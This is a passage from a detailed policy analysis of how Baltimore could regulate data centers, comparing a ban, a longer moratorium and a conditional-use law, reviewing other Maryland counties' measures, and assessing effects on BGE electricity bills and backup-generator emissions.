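It is less clear what a court would do if no member introduced the ordinance or the committee never voted on it. A judge would have no decision or findings to review and would be reluctant to order elected officials to pass a law. Even so, a company could argue that the Council had created an approval process and then refused to use it. Inaction would probably stop a project for months or years, but relying on it in the long term would be risky.

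### A stricter test is possible

The Council could reduce the problem by writing its own standard for refusal. Melody Butler, a Montgomery County landscaper, challenged the county's denial of a special exception for her business. The county's law let its board consider the ordinary effects of a use along with unusual ones. In *Montgomery County v. Butler* (Harrell, 2010), the court held that the county had the discretion to enact such a test and upheld the denial.

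Porter's bill could include a similar provision, which might allow the Council to consider a data center's normal exhaust and noise together with the pollution a neighborhood already has, and to refuse the project if the total was too high. Montgomery County gets its zoning power from a different state statute, so the precedent doesn't guarantee that Baltimore would win. But the provision would be one of the most useful amendments for residents, because it would weaken the presumption they fear.

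Numerical standards would also help. Paquette says the examiner in the Harford County case largely dismissed a neighbor's complaints about generator noise, light and stormwater as unsubstantiated. Paquette blames the lack of specific written limits. If Baltimore's law set a maximum noise level at the property line, a neighbor could measure the noise and show that a project would exceed it.

### A federal challenge to the moratorium

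Porter also worries that the federal government could challenge the moratorium, but in the published coverage she doesn't name a law or lawsuit that would do so. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers and open federal land to them, but the order did not override city zoning.

A December 2025 order came closer to what Porter describes. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and it directed officials to draft a bill overriding such laws. But it barred them from proposing to override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms." The permitting exception leaves some room for concern, but a city rule about where a large building can go is a poor target for a campaign against AI regulation.

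Earlier in 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local regulation of AI systems, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Even this broad proposal targeted rules about AI itself, so it would have been hard to apply to zoning. All of these measures date from 2025, and a later federal law could go further.

If the federal government sued, Baltimore would be an odd first target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) reviews 42 local measures, 14 of them moratoriums, and describes a statewide pause on data center permits that New York's governor ordered in July 2026. A case against New York would affect far more construction than one against Baltimore.

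Passing Porter's bill early would give the city some protection if a judge struck down the moratorium, because the bill's approval process would already be law. Early passage probably wouldn't end the moratorium by accident, since the more restrictive of two provisions governs under the zoning code. The Council could remove any doubt by stating in the bill that the moratorium continues.

The bill would be safest if Congress treated data centers as it treated cell towers in 1996. That year's law let local governments keep their zoning power over towers, but they could not prohibit wireless service, and they had to act on applications within a reasonable time and support refusals with substantial evidence. A similar law for data centers would probably invalidate a ban and might invalidate a long moratorium, while a conditional-use process with clear standards could survive. This is a good argument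 for the bill, but it depends on Congress passing such a law.

None of the city's options would reliably stop the federal government from building its own data centers. *Can the county home to the NSA and US Cyber Command ban data centers?* (Gellman, 2026) makes this point about a proposed ban in Anne Arundel County. Federal agencies generally don't need local zoning approval for their own buildings on federal land.

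### What the state could override

The state poses a more immediate risk because Baltimore's zoning power comes from it. The Baltimore City Zoning Code's *Purpose, Applicability, Short Title* says the code exists partly to carry out powers that the state's Land Use Article gives the city. The General Assembly could take some of those powers back or create a state license for data centers.

The state has done something similar with energy projects. In 2019 Maryland's highest court ruled that the state's approval process for large solar farms overrode county zoning. State regulators consider county rules but make the final decision. A state license for data centers could likewise override Baltimore's rules, whether the city had a ban, a moratorium or Porter's process.

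So far the state has mostly moved toward restrictions, including the ban that covers Baltimore Peninsula. But labor and industry groups still want construction, and a future legislature could decide that counties and cities were blocking projects the whole state needed. That legislature might see Porter's bill as less obstructive than a ban, but the bill would have no more legal protection against a state override.

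### A ban, a longer moratorium or a conditional-use law

The three main options would leave the city with different legal problems.

| | Permanent ban | Renewed moratorium | Conditional-use law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the city would have to justify | One rule for the whole city | Why it needs more time | Each refusal, with evidence about the site |
| Can it rely on harms common to all data centers? | Yes | Yes, as reasons for study | Only to a limited extent, unless the law sets its own test |
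| Main legal weakness | A vague or overly broad definition | Repeated extensions without progress | The presumption that the use is compatible |
| Risk from a federal law like the one on cell towers | High | High if the pause is long | Lower |
| What could still get built | Federal projects and facilities below any size limit | The same, plus anything approved after it expires | Any project that wins approval |

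A well-written ban would probably survive a legal challenge under current law. Because the Council would be setting policy for the whole city, the ban would need only a reasonable connection to public health or welfare. The Council could cite power prices and greenhouse gases, which would do little to justify refusing a single project. Landowners would struggle to claim compensation because they could still use their land for other things.

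AI Now notes that some local governments can't ban data centers outright under existing law, but Baltimore already bans several other lawful industries. Its ban on crude oil terminals is a useful model. It defines crude oil and the facilities covered, and excludes terminals that rail carriers own or operate, presumably because federal law limits local control of railroads. A data center ban could similarly define its terms and exclude ordinary telecommunications equipment.

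Paquette argues that Harford County's one-sentence ban is vulnerable because it has no definitions or size limits, and that companies could also claim it restricts free speech. The concern about definitions is reasonable, but Baltimore's moratorium already has a definition and a 10 MW threshold, which a ban could reuse. The speech argument is much weaker. It relies on a 1986 Supreme Court decision about cable television in Los Angeles, which let a company's claim proceed but did not find the city's rules unconstitutional. A law based on noise and electricity use has little to do with what the computers store. Paquette was also promoting replacement language for the county's ban, and so had a reason to stress the dangers.

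A renewed moratorium would be easiest to defend while the city was still working on its zoning rules. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of building moratoriums around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation for landowners, but it suggested that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." An extension to finish the rules after the March 2027 study would be reasonable, but a third or fourth extension with no draft would look like an undeclared ban. The Howard County Council tried to avoid that impression by stating in its moratorium that it did not intend to prohibit data centers permanently.

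A pause can still lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now. A ban in Baltimore would probably have to come from the Council, because residents may not be able to pass one by ballot measure. Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a ban in June 2026 with 86 percent support. But the Federation of American Scientists reports that Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a vote in Frederick County, partly because it found that zoning ordinances aren't subject to referendum.

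Conditional use is the weakest of the three approaches at keeping every data center out, since the city would have to defend each refusal, but it is better at controlling the ones that get built. AI Now ranks local measures roughly from most to least powerful and puts bans first, but it still calls a separate conditional-use process the most important requirement, especially for places that don't yet have data centers. It also recommends that cities be able to revoke approval if an owner breaks the conditions. The Council could ban facilities above a certain size and require conditional-use approval for smaller ones.

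Any of these laws could also fail because of a procedural mistake, like the missing notice that defeated the earlier Harford Road zoning plan. Seven residents sued over the omission, Shen reported, and a data center company could make the same argument against a ban.

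## Bans and pauses in other Maryland counties

Maryland's counties have already tried most of the options Baltimore is debating. Nachman (2026), in *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*, counted 13 counties with temporary moratoriums on August 10 and one, Harford, with a ban. Anne Arundel has since added another pause. The table gives the latest known position in Baltimore's neighbors and central Maryland's other large counties. "Unknown" marks details missing from the published accounts.

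| County | Measure | Date | Size threshold | Ends | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harford | Permanent ban | June 9, 2026 | None | No end date | None known |
| Baltimore County | Pause, extended once | Feb. 2 and Sept. 22, 2026 | Unknown | Around the end of 2027 | Unknown |
| Anne Arundel | Pause | Oct. 5, 2026 | None in MW | Jan. 31, 2028, at the latest | Plans already filed; adjoining phases of existing sites |
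| Prince George's | Pause, after earlier ones | July 2026 | Unknown | July 2028 | Unknown |
| Montgomery | Pause and zoning prohibition | July 28, 2026 | 25 MW | Early 2028 (pause only) | Projects with building permits |
| Howard | Pause | June 1, 2026 | None | Nov. 2, 2027, at the latest | Approved plans; state and local government |
| Carroll | Pause | Feb. 19, 2026 | Unknown | About Feb. 19, 2027 | Unknown |
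| Frederick | Pause by executive order, extended once | July 1, 2026; extended in September | Unknown | July 1, 2027 (originally the end of 2026) | Approved projects |

### Harford County's ban

In April 2026 Bryan Cornell heard a rumor that the golf course behind his property in Harford County might become a data center campus. He and Krissy Flatau, who lives across the street from the course, founded a group called Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford. On April 21 Councilman Jacob Bennett introduced a bill to pause new data centers for 90 days, according to WMAR-2 News' *Mapping the data center rush*.

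County Executive Bob Cassilly thought the pause to develop "guardrails" for data centers was pointless. He said the county had already researched the subject and found that it lacked the electrical capacity for hyperscale data centers. On May 6 he proposed a permanent ban. CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers* reported that one of his officials, Steven Overbay, told the council a single hyperscale data center could use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, about the number of households in the county. At 12 megawatt-hours per home a year, that is about 137 MW of continuous demand. This is a good reason to keep out a facility of that size, but the ban also covers a 2 MW facility.

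The council held its first hearing on May 19. The golf course's general manager offered an agreement on land preservation, taxpayer protection and local jobs, and union leaders spoke in support. Ryan Ambrose of UA Local 486 argued that a ban would send the jobs and revenue "somewhere else," according to WMAR-2 News' *Harford County Council moves forward with emergency legislation to ban data centers*. The council dropped the 90-day pause that night and made Cassilly's ban an emergency bill, to take effect as soon as he signed it.

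On June 9 so many people came to the final hearing that some had to wait outside. Forty-six spoke, for and against, and the council then passed the ban 7–0, according to WMAR-2 News' *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers*. Cassilly signed it the next day. The process took 50 days from Bennett's bill, almost exactly as long as Baltimore's Council took to pass a one-year moratorium.

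The ordinance prohibits data centers in every zoning district. The county's zoning code had not allowed them before, but according to Baltimore Fishbowl, Cassilly wanted to make sure that nobody could approve one "administratively." The same could happen in Baltimore if an official decides that a data center fits one of the generic uses in the city's zoning code.

Harford's law is short because the council was in a hurry. State Senator JB Jennings warned that the wrong terminology would shut down things it shouldn't, and council members said they were open to amending the language later. Paquette points out that the county code already defines a "data processing center" so broadly that any facility using a single computer to process or transmit data would count. If a court used that definition, the ban would cover almost every office in the county. Paquette's own replacement is too narrow.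 It would permit only telecommunications facilities of up to 5 MW and require at least 100 acres for each, nearly three times the size of the Verizon site it is modeled on.

The golf course's owner, Bill Vasilakopoulos, wanted strict regulations instead of a ban. He complained in a letter that the council was acting "without the County's supporting studies in the public record," according to WCBM's *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers*. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his complaint was fair. If the county's research showed that the grid couldn't support a data center, publishing it would have strengthened the case for the ban.

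The Maryland Tech Council said the law exposed the county to lawsuits. No lawsuit had been reported by December 5, 2026, almost six months after Cassilly signed the law. The lack of reported suits is weak evidence that the law is sound, because a landowner who had no right to build a data center before the ban lost little by it and so has little to sue over. Opponents may find it easier to go to the General Assembly, where Jennings expected the issue to come up next.

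### Baltimore County's pause and the Woodlawn site

Baltimore County, which nearly surrounds the city, first permitted data centers almost by accident. In 2024, the county was trying to buy a former power plant site in Middle River, on its east side, for a park. As part of the deal, Councilman David Marks proposed zoning that would let the owners keep about 30 acres for battery storage. His bill also allowed data centers. "No one was thinking about data centers," Marks told The Banner in early 2026. The bill passed 6–1. It allowed data centers only east of Pulaski Highway and south of Liberty Road, in some of the county's lower-income and minority communities.

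Councilman Julian Jones said he had voted yes partly because members traditionally defer to the colleague whose district a zoning bill concerns. In Baltimore, that custom might help a neighborhood whose own member opposed a data center. In the county, it helped a bill about an east-side park open land on the west side too. (Pat Young, who represents that part of the west side, also voted for it.)

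In December 2025, Woodlawn residents faced a proposal for a 150 MW data center. Security Land & Development Co. wanted to build it on 42 acres, replacing a vacant Social Security building, and to give BGE another five acres for a substation. About 100 residents came to a meeting at the local high school to oppose the plan. According to Nature Forward's *Woodlawn Data Center, Baltimore, MD*, the Social Security Administration once ran a data center on the campus that used 5 MW, so the new one would need thirty times as much power.

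More than 10,000 people used to work in the building. An electricians' union official estimated that the data center would bring 1,000 construction jobs. Nature Forward, which opposes the project, expects fewer than 100 permanent jobs, perhaps 30 to 50. Its estimate is consistent with the industry's figures, which work out to fewer than 85 direct jobs at a facility of this size.

Its health figures are less reliable. It reports that 78.7 percent of people in the area have asthma, but the figure is almost certainly a percentile ranking against other parts of Maryland, not a share of residents. Baltimore's Health Department would need to check for mistakes like this in any health equity assessment under Porter's bill.

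On February 2, 2026, the county council voted unanimously to stop issuing data center permits while the Planning Board studied the subject. The pause would end 90 days after the council received the study, or on January 1, 2027, at the latest. The developer's lawyer, Christopher Mudd, had told members that his client was close to a deal with an operator. He joined business groups and unions in asking for a shorter pause, but an amendment to end it on August 30 failed 5–2, The Banner reported. Nobody had yet applied for a permit to build the data center, so the council acted in time to stop it.

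The county's task force presented its draft report to the Planning Board on July 16. The Banner (2026) listed its main recommendations:

- Data centers would go mainly in industrial areas, and at least 750 feet from homes.
- In overburdened and underserved communities, an administrative law judge would review each project.
- No developer could build one without special approval or receive county financial incentives.
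- Developers would have to show that the utilities had enough capacity, limit water use and sign an agreement with the county on environmental harm.

The draft's minimum distance from homes would protect residents in a way that Porter's bill may not, since coverage of her bill mentions no such distance. But the draft was written for a suburban and rural county and would be hard to apply in Baltimore. A 750-foot buffer around a single house covers about 41 acres, so the rule would exclude data centers from most of a city built of rowhouses. That might suit residents who want a ban, but it would also push any remaining projects onto large industrial sites, and the people nearest those sites already have the worst pollution. Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP raised the same problem with the draft. She said the county should look at other places, "not just minority communities," according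 to WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*.

The Planning Board planned to vote on the report on September 17, but no account of the vote had appeared by December 5. On September 22, the county council extended the pause by a year, Bansil reported. Marks had originally proposed six months. Voters were about to elect a new council, with nine members instead of seven, and he didn't want a lame-duck council to rush the rules. Seven of the nine Democratic candidates had promised to seek a one-year extension, and one, Shawn McIntosh, wanted a ban. The new members will start with a set of recommendations and about a year to act on them.

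### Anne Arundel County's choice of a pause over a ban

Anne Arundel County came much closer to a ban. Its zoning code permitted data centers in all three kinds of industrial district and, as a conditional use, in some commercial areas near the airport and Fort Meade. Councilman Nathan Volke wanted to ban them, and the bill that reached the council on July 20 would have removed them from every district that allowed them, according to Bergsman (2026), in *Fiscal Note*. The bill was more carefully written than Harford's ban because it exempted government facilities and server rooms smaller than 2,500 square feet.

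On September 21 the Anne Arundel County Council amended its bill to replace the ban with a pause. Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, described this as the council passing the moratorium, but the bill still needed another hearing. The council passed the amended bill 7–0 on October 5, with Volke voting yes. County Executive Steuart Pittman signed it on October 12, and it took effect on November 26. The pause will end on January 31, 2028, a little over 14 months later, or sooner if the council passes comprehensive rules.

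In the preamble to *Bill No. 63-26* (2026), the Anne Arundel County Council said that its rules predated the current demand for data centers and that it wanted time for research and for residents to give their views. It also said it did not intend to prohibit data centers permanently. The preamble doesn't explain why members dropped the ban they had first considered. They may have been reluctant to outlaw an industry the county already had, especially when the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command could keep building on federal land whatever the council did.

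The law lets owners of existing sites build future phases on adjacent or adjoining land during the pause, with no limit on the size of those phases. This helps facilities such as the Sandy Farms Data Center, a 109,455-square-foot building south of the airport. A similar clause in any extension of Baltimore's moratorium could let Johns Hopkins keep expanding at Bayview.

Developers could also avoid the pause by filing early. Any project with a plan on file before November 26 can continue, so companies had 66 days after the council announced the change to submit one. It isn't clear whether any did. Baltimore's moratorium had a similar 30-day delay before it took effect.

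The law leaves more time for writing rules than Baltimore's does. A work group has ten months to report, until late September 2027, which leaves the council about 127 days before the pause ends. Baltimore's Council will have between 43 and 92 days. Until the pause ends, council members can consider another zoning bill on data centers only if it follows the work group's recommendations or there is an emergency. Someone who still wants a ban would first have to persuade the work group or get the council to repeal that restriction. The council also repealed a property tax break for data centers.

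### Where the other pauses have led

Prince George's County first paused data centers in September 2025 and extended the pause by executive order in January 2026, according to *Maryland Moratoria*, an independent dataset. Between those dates, a task force issued a 462-page report that recommended allowing data centers under certain conditions and with a strong local say in where they went, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Report offers 14 recommendations to guide data centers in Prince George's County* (2025). The council then adopted a two-year pause in July. Its chair, Krystal Oriadha, wanted a full ban and called the pause "what the council could agree on," according to Azha's *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*.

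Montgomery County's executive imposed a six-month pause in June, and Atmosphere Data Centers, which wants to build in Dickerson, appealed. On July 28 the council replaced that pause with an 18-month one for data centers of 25 MW or more, which The Banner reported would be harder to challenge. The council also changed the zoning code, so large data centers will still be illegal if the pause ends before permanent rules are ready. *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026) had proposed prohibiting hyperscale data centers in every zone as a "bridge" to those rules.

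Baltimore could copy this, which would answer Porter's worry about a gap without creating an approval process before the study is finished.

Howard County's pause also bars the county from treating data centers as "any other approved use," so a developer can't relabel one as light industry. Christiana Rigby, the pause's sponsor, told The Banner that the county wanted to decide "how and where" to have data centers. In the 2025 tax year, Howard collected about $552,000 from its existing data centers, far less than the $13.5 million a year that the hypothetical 50 MW facility would pay Baltimore. Howard gives data centers a tax credit, which may explain part of the difference.

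Carroll County's one-year pause is due to end in February 2027, and no later account of its plans had surfaced by December 5.

Frederick County is the clearest example of a county that paused data centers and then allowed them. In 2023 County Executive Jessica Fitzwater paused data centers and set up a work group to recommend rules. In December 2025 the council limited them to a zone of about 2,600 acres, down from 5,000 acres of industrial land. The zone was about 1,000 acres larger than the county's planning commission had recommended. More than 20,000 people signed petitions for a referendum, but data center companies challenged it. A judge sided with the companies, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*, and on June 30 the Maryland Supreme Court kept the measure off the November ballot. Fitzwater ordered a new pause the next day, but it couldn't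 undo approvals the county had already given. The order was to last until the end of 2026, Nachman reported, and in September Fitzwater extended it to July 1, 2027.

None of the pauses in these counties is known to have become a permanent ban. Harford's ban replaced a pause that never took effect. Elsewhere, pauses have mostly led to longer ones, and the expert groups that have reported so far, in Prince George's and Baltimore counties, recommended allowing data centers under conditions. Cornell and other campaigners told Nachman that moratoriums simply give counties a chance to allow data centers later. Frederick's experience supports that view, but Prince George's extended its pause even after its task force recommended allowing them.

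Baltimore's planners will probably recommend some form of conditional approval too, which would be a problem for residents who want the Council to wait for the study and then pass a ban.

### How Baltimore differs

Harford's campaigners had an easier job than Baltimore's. They were fighting a specific project on a golf course, the county executive wrote the ban, and council members voted on it five months before an election. No one in Baltimore's government is known to have introduced a citywide ban, and Mayor Scott and the Council don't face voters until 2028.

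The electrical argument is also different in Baltimore. Cassilly could say that Harford didn't have enough power for a hyperscale data center, but BGE planned to bring hundreds of megawatts to Baltimore Peninsula. State law currently keeps data centers off that site, but the city hasn't published any finding that its grid couldn't serve one elsewhere. The planners' study is supposed to cover that question.

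Land may be the most important difference between Baltimore and these counties. Baltimore has about 7,000 people per square mile, compared with about 600 in Harford, and it has no farmland to protect and nothing like Frederick's 2,600-acre zone. A ban would block fewer possible projects in Baltimore than in Frederick because the city has fewer places to put them. But many more people are likely to live close to any data center the Council allows.

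## The evidence on electricity bills, air, water and noise

A data center can raise electricity bills hundreds of miles away, but its exhaust and noise mostly reach the people who live near it. A ban in Baltimore would therefore do more to keep new pollution away from residents than to hold down their electricity bills.

### What a BGE household pays for

A BGE electric bill has two main parts. Delivery, also called distribution, covers BGE's local wires, poles and substations. Supply covers the electricity itself and the cost of bringing it to the Baltimore area. The breakdown below follows the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *A Consumer's Guide To Summer 2025 Electric Rates* (2025).

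| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Which data centers can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (supply) | The electricity a household uses | Those anywhere on PJM's grid |
| Capacity (supply) | Having enough power plants ready for the highest demand | Those anywhere on PJM's grid |
| Transmission (supply) | High-voltage lines | Local ones and, for regional lines, distant ones |
| Distribution (delivery) | Local wires, poles and substations | Mainly those in BGE's territory |

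Customers also pay taxes and a surcharge for energy-efficiency programs.

The office's *Why is my summer BGE bill so high?* puts BGE's supply cost at about 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer 2026. A household that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the office's average for BGE customers, would pay $112.50 for supply, $44.10 for distribution (at 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour) and a fixed charge of $10. Supply is about two-thirds of the $166.60 total, before taxes and surcharges.

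### How data centers raise the price of capacity

The effect of data centers is best documented for capacity, which PJM buys in auctions. PJM forecasts the region's highest demand and adds a reserve. Power plant owners offer to have a certain amount of generation ready for a year, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. Every accepted plant generally gets the price offered by the last one PJM needed.

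A data center can pay its own bill in full and still make its neighbors' bills much higher. Suppose a small grid needs 100 MW of capacity, and plants offer 100 MW at $50 per megawatt a day and another 10 MW at $300. Without a data center, customers pay $5,000 a day. If a 10 MW data center opens, the price rises to $300 for all 110 MW, or $33,000 a day. The data center pays $3,000 of that, and the other customers pay $30,000, although they use no more power than before.

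Something similar has happened across PJM since 2024. The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each service year begins on June 1.

| Year of service | PJM-wide price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought, at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
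| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

The price in PJM's latest auction, held in July 2026, fell slightly only because the cap that PJM had agreed on with the region's governors fell. PJM's simulation of the same auction without a cap produced a price of $554.72 across most of the region. Even at the capped price, PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of what its reliability standard required (PJM, 2026), a shortfall roughly equal to BGE's entire peak demand.

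Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the charges in the July auction. He put their share of charges over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. These totals probably include some of what data centers pay for their own capacity, so households don't bear all of the cost.

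Other analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimated that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. The two explanations are compatible, because new demand can push prices up while a bad model makes the increase larger. Some of the same dollars may appear in both estimates.

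PJM also charges customers for data centers that don't exist yet, because it buys capacity to meet a forecast. Utilities tell PJM how much new demand they expect, but a company may later abandon its project. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) cited Amazon, which dropped a planned data center at Calvert Cliffs in southern Maryland. The office also noted that Exelon, BGE's parent company, had recently cut its projection of "high probability" data center demand by 11,000 MW after trying to remove speculative projects. PJM had already held auctions using forecasts that probably included some of those projects.

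Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* that in November state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. No result from that auction had surfaced by December 5, 2026.

### The price increase in dollars a month

The largest jump reached Baltimore households in June 2025. In *Maryland customers face years of higher electricity rates from regional market problems*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimated that the average BGE residential bill would rise by $21 a month, or about $250 a year. About $5 of the monthly increase had a different cause, the cost of keeping power plants near Baltimore open past their planned closing dates because the grid still needed them.

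That leaves about $16 a month for capacity. If data centers accounted for 46 percent of it, their average share over the four auctions, they added a little over $7 a month to a typical BGE bill. This figure is rough because the share differs from one auction to the next.

The capacity price in BGE's area that year was about $466 per megawatt-day, far above the PJM-wide price, partly because PJM had left the Brandon Shores and H.A. Wagner plants out of the auction, according to *Energy Bills Likely to Tick up Again in 2026*. PJM later changed that rule, and the area's price has matched the PJM-wide price in every auction since. Some of the 2025 increase therefore came from how PJM treated two old plants in Anne Arundel County. The latest auction price is close to the previous one, so customers should see little change when it takes effect in June 2028, Utility Dive reported.

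Transmission adds a smaller amount to bills. PJM has approved new high-voltage lines mostly to serve data centers outside Maryland, and under its rules, Maryland customers pay part of the cost. The People's Counsel estimated that lines from three recent planning rounds would cost the average Maryland residential customer $345 over ten years, or about $2.90 a month.

### BGE's own spending on wires and pipes

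Much of the anger at Council hearings was about total bills, which also include BGE's spending on its local network. In 2026, BGE asked the Public Service Commission for another $156.1 million a year from electric customers. In *Consumer's Guide to: BGE's Proposed Electric Rate Increase* (2026), the People's Counsel calculated that this would add about $8.58 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. This increase would be separate from any caused by PJM's auctions.

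BGE says the money is for safe and reliable service, but the People's Counsel disputes much of the request. BGE wants to raise its allowed profit for shareholders from 9.5 to 10.4 percent, charge for investments the commission had rejected, and collect a larger share of its costs from residential customers. None of these three requests depends on a data center. If the commission approves everything, BGE's electric distribution rates will have risen 58 percent since 2020.

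A household that heats with gas can get a very large winter bill, especially in a cold month, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with data centers. BGE's gas delivery rate was due to reach 94 cents per therm in 2026, according to *Why is my BGE bill so high?*, another guide from the People's Counsel. CBS News reported that BGE's delivery rates raised the average gas bill by $2.65 a month in January 2026 and the average electric bill by $1.07.

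Residents are right that data centers have made their electricity more expensive. But banning them wouldn't have prevented most of a $1,000 winter bill.

### How far a city ban could protect bills

David Lapp, the People's Counsel, said in *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* that "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland." Baltimore households pay for data center growth in places such as Northern Virginia, and the City Council has no authority over that growth.

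The hypothetical 50 MW data center would make up about 0.03 percent of the roughly 156,000 MW that PJM wanted for 2028–29. It would not have changed the price in the July auction, because PJM was already 6,831 MW short and the price was at the $325 cap. A small addition could affect the price more once the cap expires, but a company turned away from Baltimore might build elsewhere on the same grid.

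Bans could affect prices if many governments adopted them and drove demand out of the region, but Baltimore's would be one of the smaller ones.

The argument for a ban is better on local costs. A large data center may need a new substation or transmission line, and other customers can end up paying for it if the project shrinks or never opens. Residents already had an example in BGE's plans for Baltimore Peninsula. The People's Counsel wants the state to make large users pay for such lines, or charge them an exit fee if they leave early. Until that happens, keeping large data centers out would remove one reason for BGE to build new substations or lines.

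PJM's plan for an emergency purchase of capacity would also divide the cost among utility areas according to how much data center growth each had forecast. PJM wants to buy up to 6,831 MW under 15-year contracts. BGE had forecast only about 100 MW of data center load for 2028, while Potomac Edison, whose territory includes Frederick County, had forecast much more. The People's Counsel estimated the most that each utility's residential customers might pay if they had to cover the whole cost.

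| Utility area | Share of the purchase | Possible cost over 15 years | Per residential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 18.9 MW | $79.6 million | $0.39 a month |
| Potomac Edison | 116.5 MW | $483.2 million | $10.63 a month |

This is a real reason to care about local data centers, but the cost would depend on whether they are in BGE's territory, not whether they are in the city, so one in Baltimore County would count the same as one in Baltimore. The figures may also change. Federal regulators only partly approved the plan in September because they were concerned about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, PJM filed a new version that would open bidding on March 1, 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*).

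### What the Utility RELIEF Act makes data centers pay for

The state has more power than the city to protect customers from higher electricity bills, and it used some of that power in the Utility RELIEF Act of 2026. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the law declares that households "should not bear the financial risks" of connecting very large electricity users. The law directs the Public Service Commission to carry this out through special rates for customers whose demand exceeds 25 MW.

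When the commission reviews those rates, it must consider whether they charge large users for the capacity and transmission costs those users cause. The legislature also intended data centers that don't supply all their own power to pay their share of any emergency capacity purchase. The commission must set up a program that lets large users volunteer to have their power interrupted.

The act also addresses inflated forecasts. The state will keep a registry in which large users must explain where their power will come from, and utilities must disclose any duplicate connection requests from those users. From July 1, 2027, a Maryland utility can't add a large project to the forecast it sends PJM unless the customer has registered.

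These protections are useful, but they leave households exposed. Maryland can't charge a data center in Virginia for raising the price in a PJM auction. Utilities sent PJM another set of forecasts in September 2026, before the registry existed. In August, the commission was still collecting comments on the new rates. Its staff had written a model version, which the People's Counsel praised but said would "not fully insulate" Maryland customers.

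PJM has proposed its own rule, which would let it cut power to new large users first during a shortage unless they had brought new supply. The rule would not cover users below 50 MW, a gap that matters particularly in Baltimore.

| Size of data center | Baltimore's moratorium applies | State's large-user rates apply | PJM's proposed rule could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 MW | Yes | No | No |
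| Over 25 and under 50 MW | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 MW or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A 20 MW data center, a plausible size for a city with little open land, would therefore not be subject to either set of charges and limits. The Council could require smaller projects to pay BGE's local costs as a condition of approval, if state law allows it. Asking the Public Service Commission, which sets the rates, would be more reliable.

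### Exhaust from backup generators

Data centers regularly run their backup diesel generators to make sure they start. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and fine particles that can get deep into the lungs. Both can make asthma worse, and fine particles also contribute to heart disease. The generators are off most of the year, and it is difficult to determine how much exhaust a data center produces overall.

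Virginia has the best evidence because it has so many data centers. A 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission found that data center generators in Northern Virginia emitted only about 7 percent of what their permits allowed in 2023. They accounted for less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions and a much smaller share of its particle emissions. The commission concluded that their effect on regional air quality was small. But a regional average doesn't measure what people living nearby breathe on days when the generators are tested.

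*The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 paper by Yuelin Han and colleagues, modeled health effects and got a more worrying result. It assumed that Virginia's data center generators emitted 10 percent of their permitted amount, and used a federal screening model to estimate 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 13 to 19 deaths a year, including some in Maryland. At the 7 percent level the audit commission reported, the asthma figure would be closer to 9,800. The asthma figures are estimates of symptom episodes, not observed cases or new patients. The model also spreads pollution across counties, so it is a poor guide to health effects on one Baltimore block.

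Neither study covers a single site of 10 to 50 MW, but federal engine standards allow a rough estimate of the emissions from one. The standards limit large emergency generators to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined, and 0.2 grams of particles, per kilowatt-hour. The figures below assume that the generators emit exactly those amounts and carry the building's full load.

| | 10 MW data center | 50 MW data center |
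|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of testing a year: gases | 1.3 metric tons | 6.4 metric tons |
| 20 hours of testing a year: particles | 40 kg | 200 kg |
| Two-day power cut: gases | 3.1 metric tons | 15.4 metric tons |
| Two-day power cut: particles | 96 kg | 480 kg |

The table's testing figures are probably high, since operators often test at partial load. Even with those figures, a long outage could be worse for neighbors than a year of tests. The cleanest type of large generator may emit only about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide and 15 percent as many particles. Requiring that type is one of the most effective conditions the Council could put on a project.

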